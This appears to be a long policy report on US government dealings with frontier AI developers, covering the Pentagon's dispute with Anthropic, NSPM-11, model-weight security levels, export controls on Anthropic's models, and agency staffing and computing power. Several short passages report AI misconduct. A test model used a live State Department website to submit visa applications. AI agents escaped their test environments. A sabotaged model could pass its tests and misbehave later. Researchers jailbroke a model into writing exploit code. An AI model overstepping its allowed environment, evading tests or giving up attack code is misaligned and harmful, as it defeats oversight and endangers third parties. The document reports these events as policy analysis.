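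On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. They had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that they probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The designation under the 2018 law has stayed in force, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems.

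### Moving off Claude

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by the start of September. They missed that deadline. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Maven and Palantir's other work had moved months earlier. It is unclear whether the rest moved on time, or whether Michael was counting systems, users or something else.

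Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to present the change as an improvement. One official who paid for Claude at home told Vincent that it did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the official attributed the difference to features GenAI.mil lacked, such as access to email, so the comparison does not show that Claude is the better model.

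The NSA has been an exception to the ban, even though it is part of the Department of Defense. The press reported in April that it was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Meanwhile, the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use Mythos. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work this closely with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

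One possible explanation is that the NSA can test a model's hacking ability on isolated computers, where sabotage would do little harm, while Maven's users depend on a model during a war. This would justify treating the two uses differently, but not claiming that Anthropic is too dangerous for any government work.

### NSPM-11

Trump signed a new policy on 5 June, while both cases were still before the courts. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced Biden's NSM-25 and has four "pillars":

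- **Adoption:** agencies should get the best models to their staff without delay.
- **Adaptation:** they should normally adapt commercial or open-source AI, and build their own where that is unsuitable.
- **Assurance:** the systems should be reliable and under government control.
- **Accountability:** commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use.

Several clauses respond to the dispute with Anthropic. Under the assurance pillar, agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that the armed forces depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Anthropic already lacked the technical means to do any of this to Claude Gov. The clause matters more for models that a company runs on its own computers, where developers often make changes without asking customers. It could also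 make Hegseth's 30-day target for new models harder to meet.

Trump's memorandum does not include Hegseth's demand for "all lawful uses", so a company might argue that it can still negotiate a limit with an agency outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA. An official could reply that a right to cancel the contract if the agency breaks the limit is a power to prevent use, and the memorandum does not settle the point.

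Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. The order also covers subcontractors, as Anthropic was through Palantir. The memorandum does not define such a pattern or give companies a way to contest a finding. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises AI suppliers to watch how agencies turn the pillars into contract terms.

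Agency heads can grant waivers of up to one year when they need a company for national security, for example to run tests or share intelligence about threats. They must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days, but not to the public. Such a waiver could cover the NSA's use of Mythos, although the NSA reportedly started using the model two months before Trump signed the memorandum.

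The memorandum's least controversial clause directs agencies to change their purchasing so that they can quickly bring in models from several suppliers, as the Pentagon had begun to do in May.

Critics were more concerned about surveillance. EPIC, a privacy group, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The accountability pillar forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, but it doesn't restrict the surveillance that Amodei was worried about, which the law already permits.

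| Deadline | Work due |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | An update to Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons |
| 3 September 2026 | A policy for governing AI in national security systems |
| 3 September 2026 | A classified annex |
| 3 October 2026 | Faster purchasing from several suppliers |
| 3 October 2026 | Shared exchanges of data and models between agencies |
| 3 October 2026 | Standard methods for testing AI |

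It is unclear whether the agencies met any of these deadlines, and some of the results may be secret. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on GenAI.mil at the end of August, but this does not prove that the Pentagon had rewritten its purchasing rules.

Of these documents, the update to Directive 3000.09 matters most to the dispute because it determines how much human control the Pentagon requires over its own weapons. That question is becoming more practical because Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

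### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes but said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons. The weapons limit applied where law or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards.

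In a staff memo leaked to The Information, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater". He was attacking a competitor that had just taken his company's place, but OpenAI's limit on weapons does have a weakness, because it would loosen if Hegseth relaxed the Pentagon's policy. Anthropic wanted limits that would not change with the policy.

OpenAI's safeguards could be more effective in practice than a promise in a contract, because software can block a request when it arrives. Anthropic had nothing like this in Claude Gov. But if OpenAI's safeguards can stop the Pentagon from using a model, they may conflict with the assurance clause that Trump signed three months later.

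Less is known about the terms for Google and xAI. Hegseth told Amodei in February that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" language before the companies reached their May agreements for classified networks, so those agreements presumably contain it. Google had already dropped its pledge not to build weapons. Some Google and OpenAI employees nevertheless filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic.

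### Elected authority and the right to refuse

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress sets limits on the armed forces, and courts can enforce them, but nobody elected Amodei. If a company can forbid the use of its model in a lawful operation, the public cannot overrule it. Another company's objections may also be less appealing. For example, a supplier with a large business in China might refuse to let its model help defend Taiwan.

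In practice, a commander who uses several companies' models cannot stop to check which company permits which operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, Joel Thayer (2026) criticised Lin for giving too little weight to this uncertainty. Thayer, who also wrote the only brief for the Pentagon, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a company taking on critical military work while keeping control over lawful uses.

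Anthropic's best argument is that a company can refuse to sell something without taking command of the military. The Pentagon could buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so. A developer also knows its product's faults, and an engine maker that states a maximum temperature is not interfering with the air force. Amodei similarly described his limits as based on knowledge of how Claude behaves. Beyond these technical grounds, Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

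"Lawful" can also be a weak safeguard in secret work, because government lawyers often decide what it means without a public hearing. For years the NSA collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, under an interpretation of the law that officials had approved in secret. A leak exposed the programme in 2013, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it, so a supplier that had refused to help would have had a good case.

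The democratic argument is a sound reason for the Pentagon to insist on its terms and to stop buying from a company that rejects them. It is a much weaker reason to ban military contractors from doing unrelated business with that company. Congress has already passed a law, the Defense Production Act, for cases in which the country urgently needs something a company will not sell, but it is uncertain whether officials could use it to remove limits from a model.

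Anthropic's argument is weakest when there is no other supplier. By Michael's account, the Pentagon relied on Anthropic alone, so a refusal could have limited what an elected government was able to do, at least for a time. Now that OpenAI and xAI are also available, the same refusal would have much less effect.

### The government as a customer

The Pentagon could decide for itself how to use GPS because it owned the satellites. It had much less power over Intel, which by the 1980s could do without military contracts.

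Anthropic's sales position was similar to Intel's. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company presented evidence in court that the designation might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. The government's power over Anthropic came mostly from its ability to frighten other customers.

Even with that power, the Pentagon did not get the unrestricted Claude it had asked for. Instead it spent more than six months replacing a model that its own officials had praised. Having several suppliers should make the next dispute less disruptive, but it also lets officials more easily reject a company's warning that a model is unsafe for some purpose, because a competitor may be willing to sell without such a warning.

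Even if the full appeals court sides with Anthropic, the Pentagon will not have to buy Claude again. A ruling for the Pentagon would matter more to other companies, because it would confirm that a supplier's refusal of contract terms can help justify excluding it from defence work as a security risk.

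## How agencies help protect models from theft and limit foreign access

In 2025, armed guards accompanied the weights of OpenAI's o3 to Los Alamos. OpenAI was already serving the same model to the public from commercial data centres, and it decided for itself how to protect those copies.

A company that designs a missile for the Pentagon signs a contract that sets rules for how it must protect sensitive information, who may work on the classified parts and how quickly it must report a break-in. Developers trained frontier models with private money, so no such contract covered the weights. Selling to the government has only partly changed this. The Pentagon's rules protect the copy of a model on its own network and whatever its staff type into it, but not the original on the developer's computers, which a thief could steal instead.

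### Copying a model and imitating it

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a trained model without paying to train it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) cited a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 but estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per 750 words. The thief can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't see what anyone does with the stolen copy.

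The weights of a large model take up terabytes, so limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them would slow a theft. Copying a two-terabyte model at one megabyte per second would take about 23 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The same connection could still carry about 200 answers of 750 words every second. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits very useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt normal work.

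Distillation lets a rival copy a model's abilities without breaking in. The rival opens accounts, sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models, as DeepSeek did when it used R1 to train smaller and cheaper ones. In April 2026 the White House described Chinese laboratories sending millions of queries to American models to copy their abilities, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but making it can cost far less than training a model from scratch. Securing the weights does not prevent distillation. A developer can limit how many answers each account receives, but the rival can open more accounts.

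Rivals can also steal the methods that make models better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to obtain these methods and notes that a person could pass on some methods in a short conversation or pick them up from a glance at a screen. An opinion article from 2025, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, treats the theft of unreleased models as the greatest concern, since these are often the most capable. It adds that a spy with access to a model in training might sabotage it so that it passes its tests but misbehaves later.

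### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, according to the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes the requirements of those below it. Companies and researchers now use the levels as a common scale.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
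| SL2 | Professional criminals making a moderate effort | Multifactor login; all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | The security standard for defence contractors; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data; vetting of investors; four independent layers |
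| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when in use for customers; protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence; eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 both concern operations by states. A leading state can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year but reserves SL5 effort for a handful of targets, which might well include a frontier model.

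The 32 experts RAND consulted mostly agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies.

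### What companies say about their own security

By August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all accepted that their best models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. They said their security would keep extremists from stealing the weights, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* by AI Lab Watch, which tracks developers' safety promises. If a state can make such weapons anyway, a company has less reason to spend heavily on keeping that state from stealing its model. This reasoning does not apply to a model like Mythos, because its hacking ability would be very useful to intelligence agencies.

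Anthropic says it meets its own "ASL-3" standard, which is meant to protect against most attackers but not the strongest. Google DeepMind recommends security levels from about SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do, and keeps SL4 for models that can carry out AI research with almost no human involvement. AI Lab Watch complains that these are only recommendations and that Google DeepMind gives no details of how it would meet them.

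A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, below the level meant to stop states. This is one writer's judgement, not an audit. The essay also credits Anthropic with some progress towards SL4, such as limiting how much data can leave its systems, although the company enforces this limit in the network and RAND recommends enforcing it in hardware.

Recent incidents suggest that even SL3 may be too high a rating. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally revealed the existence of Mythos Preview through a misconfigured website system, and later that month it exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a group of unauthorised users gained access to the model through a contractor's access. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) records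 this case in a database of AI incidents. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights, but outsiders using a contractor's login are easier to stop than a foreign intelligence agency.

Other researchers are trying to make the top level achievable. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a national programme to develop the missing technology. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of detailed requirements in May 2026.

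### What the agencies offer

In NSPM-11, Trump told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to form security partnerships with "willing" companies by 3 October, working through the NSA's AI Security Center. The center belongs to a part of the NSA that already helps defence contractors. The White House text lists several kinds of help, but none is compulsory for either side.

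The most obvious way agencies can help is by sharing threat intelligence. The NSA may learn from intercepted messages that a foreign agency plans to hack a developer, or which software weakness it plans to use. With a warning, the developer could fix the weakness before the attack. But the warning may reveal how the NSA found out, and few of the developer's engineers have security clearances. The Cipher Brief article therefore recommends sharing warnings in both classified and unclassified forms.

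The agencies can also take part in joint exercises, in which specialists attack a system to find its faults. Government specialists know more about how foreign intelligence services work than the good hackers a company can hire. The agencies can also help vet staff, using records of foreign contacts and security investigations that an employer cannot see.

Some of the research is hard for a company to justify alone. For example, RAND wanted a secure device that would let engineers use a model without being able to copy its weights. Every developer would benefit from it, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Help for data centres would cover both physical and computer security, because an attacker who can't get into the building may still be able to break in through the software that controls the cooling.

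Trump also offered developers technical support like that given to defence contractors. Developers would get much of the same protection as contractors without having to take on their obligations. An agency can advise a developer to reach SL4, but the memorandum doesn't give it the power to require this.

### Which partnerships exist

The agencies have not published a list of partners. Defense One reported that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, spoke in August of "a lot of conversations" with frontier companies but named none. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 8 December the agency said it was collaborating with AI companies because foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" them. The agency again named no companies and did not say what kinds of help it was giving.

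The best-documented cooperation concerns encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind code-breaking. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it. It is unclear whether all of them did. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

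Reuters reported that the NSA was also considering firmer rules, which might require government clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and give the agency the first look at important findings. The NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). If Reuters is right, the NSA may also decide who can do some of the research at a developer that asks it for protection. That could make companies slower to report discoveries, although these three did report theirs.

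The FBI's part is less clear. Government Executive (2026) reported that NSPM-11 calls on the FBI, the intelligence director's office and the national cyber director to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. Trump addressed the memorandum to the FBI's director, among others, but the unclassified text gives the bureau no task of its own. The passage on partnerships applies to the national security agencies generally and is mostly about getting new models to their staff. The FBI already investigates computer break-ins and economic espionage, so a developer that suspects a theft would normally call it.

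The director of national intelligence must help form the security partnerships and give priority to collecting and analysing intelligence about foreign AI. If analysts know what Chinese developers are missing, they can better guess what Chinese spies will try to steal. The current director, Jay Clayton, publicly backed the companies' December statement on encryption and called their cooperation with government essential.

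### The cost to companies with foreign staff

Tighter security is hardest on companies that recruit from abroad, as all the leading developers do. According to Katrina Mulligan, about half of OpenAI's research team were not "US persons". If access to the weights required a clearance, most of these people would lose access, and the company would need to replace them or divide its work in two.

If companies restrict what people can do with a model's weights, they have less need to restrict access based on who those people are. Most researchers need to run experiments on a model but never need to copy its weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a number of people in the low tens, while others thought this neither necessary nor practical. Software that allows experiments but prevents copying makes it easier to decide how many people should have access.

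It does not protect research ideas, which colleagues have to discuss. A company that kept its foreign researchers out of those discussions would lose much of the reason for employing them. Citizenship is also not a reliable test of loyalty. A foreign government may find it easier to threaten an employee whose family lives under its control, but it can also pay an American. Vetting each person is fairer than screening by citizenship and probably more effective, but it takes longer.

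### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing such models with organisations that defend important software.

Amazon researchers then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software weaknesses and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

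Anthropic could not check millions of users' nationalities that evening, so it switched off both models for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases. Lutnick did give the general reason in the letter that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026).

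Officials call this kind of order an "is-informed" letter. It tells one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules may allow. The Commerce Department has often sent chip companies such letters about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found that the method was not new but called the order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in every country.

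A note by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds for the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require licences where a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

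### How the NSA lost Mythos 5

One Friday that June, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. Lutnick's order did not target American intelligence staff, but the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, reportedly had permission to use Mythos only through Project Glasswing.

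The Commerce Department had interrupted the teams' search for weaknesses in the government's own defences to keep Mythos, the tool they were using, from foreign spies. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks.

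The Pentagon avoided this problem with GPS because its own receivers could remove the errors it added to the civilian signal. The NSA had no equivalent for Mythos 5, which it reached through a service that Anthropic also ran for other customers. A separate copy on a government network, like Claude Gov, would probably have kept working.

The departments were also acting on different plans. Ten days before the letter, Trump had made the NSA's director responsible for judging which models had dangerous hacking abilities. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* points out that neither that order nor NSPM-11 gave a task to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls. The NSA may have advised Lutnick privately, but if so, nobody seems to have protected the agency's access.

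### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable, but he released it first. It had a short list of known users, while almost anyone could sign up for Fable.

The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The restrictions that had affected the NSA were also gone by August.

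According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

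Anthropic also tested whether eight other models could produce the attack code, the hardest result of the Amazon technique. All of them could, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its product back, but other researchers could easily have checked such a claim. If it is correct, Chinese intelligence officers did not need Fable to produce this code. Officials may have feared that the technique would lead to something worse, but they have not published evidence that it did.

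### Whether models should be controlled exports

Export law covers products with both civilian and military uses, and a model that can find software weaknesses and write working attacks fits that description well. Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the legal reasoning, accepts that public evidence supports the concern about foreign military intelligence. The law also works quickly. The government had no other obvious way to restrict a released model within a day, and legislation would have taken months at least. Access controls could also make distillation harder by limiting rivals' ability to collect a model's answers and train their own models on them.

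The legal case for export controls is strongest for model weights, because sending a file of weights to Shanghai looks much like sending any other controlled software there. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that covered the weights of advanced models. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have stifled innovation.

Treating access as an export is much more doubtful. A foreign customer who asks Fable a question receives an answer, not the model. The export bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power to control remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters think the bureau lacks that power. An Anthropic customer,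 a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the June order, arguing that it went beyond the law.

There are also practical objections to restricting access by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's note, warns that developers and their customers may need ways to establish each user's nationality. Spies can evade the restriction by using a false identity or an American accomplice, and it takes a work tool away from honest foreign users, such as Canadian engineers. Foreign companies that have suddenly lost an American model also have a good reason to keep a Chinese one in reserve.

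Controlling only model weights and access from a short list of hostile countries would avoid many of these problems. This would not have excluded every foreigner, as Lutnick wanted, but he did not publicly explain why foreign users such as a Canadian hospital posed the same risk as a Russian intelligence service. Mayer Brown suggests the department could publish the technical features that make a model subject to control, using an existing category for newly sensitive technologies. Developers would then know before a release whether they needed a licence, and the NSA could arrange its own access in advance.

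## The staff, computing power and money inside government

President Trump's two directives of June 2026 gave AI work to about a dozen departments and White House offices. Only Congress can provide new money, so each department or office had to find people and computers within its existing budget or ask Congress for more.

### Who does what

Horizon, which places technical specialists in government, went through both documents and listed the tasks each office had received. These are the main ones.

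| Office | Executive Order 14409 (2 June) | NSPM-11 (5 June) |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Lead the clearinghouse for software weaknesses; help develop the classified benchmark | None |
| NSA | Help develop the benchmark; decide which models are "covered" | Form security partnerships with developers; help write a strategy for managing AI risks |
| CISA | Order civilian agencies to fix their defences; help them, the states and infrastructure companies get AI security tools; help develop the benchmark | None |
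| Energy | None | Build secure computing facilities and a test range; apply its Genesis Mission to national security |
| Commerce | Advise on the benchmark and the voluntary framework, through NIST | None |
| Director of national intelligence | None | Give priority to intelligence on foreign AI; help set up shared data and models; help design AI training for staff |
| Office of Personnel Management | Hire more cybersecurity specialists | Create a reserve of outside AI experts |

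Some of these duties overlap. The Treasury runs the clearinghouse, but CISA already kept the government's public list of software weaknesses that attackers are known to use, and it works with power and water companies as well as banks. The Treasury had done little on AI before 2026, and it probably got the job because Secretary Scott Bessent had reacted faster than most officials to Anthropic's Mythos, calling in the heads of the largest banks on the day the company announced the model.

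Testing is also divided among agencies. CAISI has the agreements with developers, the NSA has the final word on models' hacking ability, and the Energy Department's weapons laboratories know most about nuclear, chemical and biological dangers. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Energy, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could assess those dangers. The division of work in the June order will help little if the next worrying model is good at biology rather than hacking.

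Overlap has some advantages, since a bank regulator and a code-breaker will notice different problems. Still, somebody has to settle disagreements, as the NSA found when the Commerce Department cut off NSA analysts' access to Mythos 5. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led the drafting of the June order, was an obvious candidate to do this, but it has only a few dozen staff, and Horizon noted that some of its AI specialists had just left.

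### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a new coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). None of the four leaders is from the Commerce Department, although CAISI is part of it.

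*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the Force has no budget and no legal powers of its own. It answers to Trump and to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. But its leaders have considerable power in their own jobs, and a developer that ignored a request from the Force would be ignoring them too. Ferguson had already opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the research group METR over AI agents that escaped from their test environments, and Michael can influence which companies the Pentagon buys from.

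The Force's first case came within days, when Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

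At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter and asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the report will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and other uses with military applications, and "model control and accountability". The Force's 120-day term began with the charter, so its deadline is about 12 February 2027, slightly later than the October announcement had implied.

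*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) relays a White House account that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The meeting gave Michael the job of designing a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and ways around their safeguards. He is an awkward choice because he buys AI for the Pentagon and wrote the memo that justified designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A company might reasonably worry that a frank report to him about a security failure would come up in its next contract negotiation. Companies would have found it easier to confide in a civilian office such as CAISI.

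Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord that Trump signed with developers in September. The accord is one page long and sets no penalties or dates. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign. By early December the six signatories had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). That is the Force's most concrete result so far, although the companies will do the work and pay for it.

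### Staff and pay

Britain's economic output is about an eighth of America's, but its main AI testing office, the AI Security Institute, has advertised a budget of £66 million (about $88 million) a year. That is nearly nine times the $10 million that CAISI, its American counterpart, received for 2024, though the figures are for different years.

The highest salary on the US government's ordinary pay scale is $197,200 in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's employees received shares worth an average of about $1.5 million that year, more than seven times the top salary on that scale, in addition to their own salaries. A few very large awards raise that average, but a government office would struggle to match even a typical OpenAI offer.

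Recruitment depends on more than pay. The British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, close to the American pay ceiling, and still recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It could offer them early access to new models, a large budget for experiments and colleagues they respected. CAISI also has early access to models, but much less money for experiments and staff.

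CISA has a more immediate staffing problem. By June 2026 it had lost roughly 1,000 people, about a third of its staff, in a year. It was also on its third acting director, with no recent director confirmed by the Senate. Some of those who left worked on matters such as election security, so work on software weaknesses has not necessarily fallen by a third. But also in June, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) announced that agencies would give priority to defending civilian and military networks, and CISA is responsible for most of the civilian ones.

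### Computing power

The United States has 74.4 per cent of the world's computing power, and private companies own almost 94 per cent of that, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers. The federal government, the states and everyone else own the remaining 6 per cent or so.

The table compares individual machines by converting each one's chips into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, based on their maximum speed at the arithmetic used in AI training.

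| Machine | Owner or host | AI chips | Rough equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 | 2,600 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | 44,500 | 44,000 |
| Colossus, early 2025 | xAI | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Solstice, announced October 2025 | Argonne, a civilian Energy laboratory | 100,000 newer chips | 230,000 |

In early 2025, one developer's site, Colossus, had about four and a half times the AI computing power of El Capitan, the government's most powerful supercomputer. El Capitan would have fallen below the size at which Biden's 2023 order required companies to report a cluster. It also spends most of its time simulating nuclear weapons, which requires more precise arithmetic than AI does. Solstice would narrow the gap with Colossus as it stood in 2025, but developers have added a great deal of computing power since.

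Whether the gap matters depends on the job. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and Venado is enough to serve scientists at three weapons laboratories. Testing takes more, because evaluators may need to run thousands of agents for days to find rare behaviour. An agency that wanted to train its own frontier model would need a machine at least on the scale of Colossus and have to replace it every few years.

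### Where the experts work

Two studies from November 2025 looked at how well the government could respond to an AI emergency. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) examined whether agencies could bring in outside specialists within days. Its researchers interviewed current and former officials, consulted experts outside government and searched public records. They counted only US citizens because of the clearance rules.

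CAISI, DARPA and the national laboratories had small groups of specialists, but most of the expertise was in companies, universities and non-profit research groups. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI alone employ hundreds of people on safety and security. People who know both AI and a second field, such as biology or hacking, were especially scarce in government. One official said the cyber agencies badly lacked staff who could manage projects combining AI and cybersecurity.

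The researchers acknowledged that they could not count these people. Companies are reluctant to describe their staff, and even the government has no full list of AI specialists with clearances. A 2023 audit had found that the Pentagon could not properly identify its own AI workforce. The conclusion that most experts work outside government hardly depends on an exact count, but the study does not show how many the government lacks.

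It found that even the quicker ways of hiring take three to six months. A secret clearance usually takes several months more, and access to the most sensitive intelligence can take over a year. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted 18 days. If the Commerce Department had started recruiting a specialist on the day it imposed them, that person would have arrived in mid-September at the earliest, more than ten weeks after the controls ended.

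Egan and colleagues assessed whether Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 would enable the government to notice new AI dangers, change policy quickly and respond to an incident. They thought the plan was a good start but left gaps in authority and funding. They also expected voluntary information-sharing to weaken as companies had more to lose from openness, and they wanted officials to prepare a mandatory system in case that happened.

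Their evidence is strongest on investment and computing power, for which they cite figures. They also describe technical expertise as concentrated in a handful of companies, but investment figures cannot show where individual experts work. The interviews in the LawAI study are better evidence for that.

Egan and colleagues recommended making CAISI the lead office for AI risks across government and giving it enough money to do the job. In June 2026 Trump instead gave the leading roles to the NSA and the Treasury. Egan and colleagues also proposed a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council. The Super Intelligence Force does some of the work they intended for that group, though with different people in charge.

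### Why slow adoption could matter

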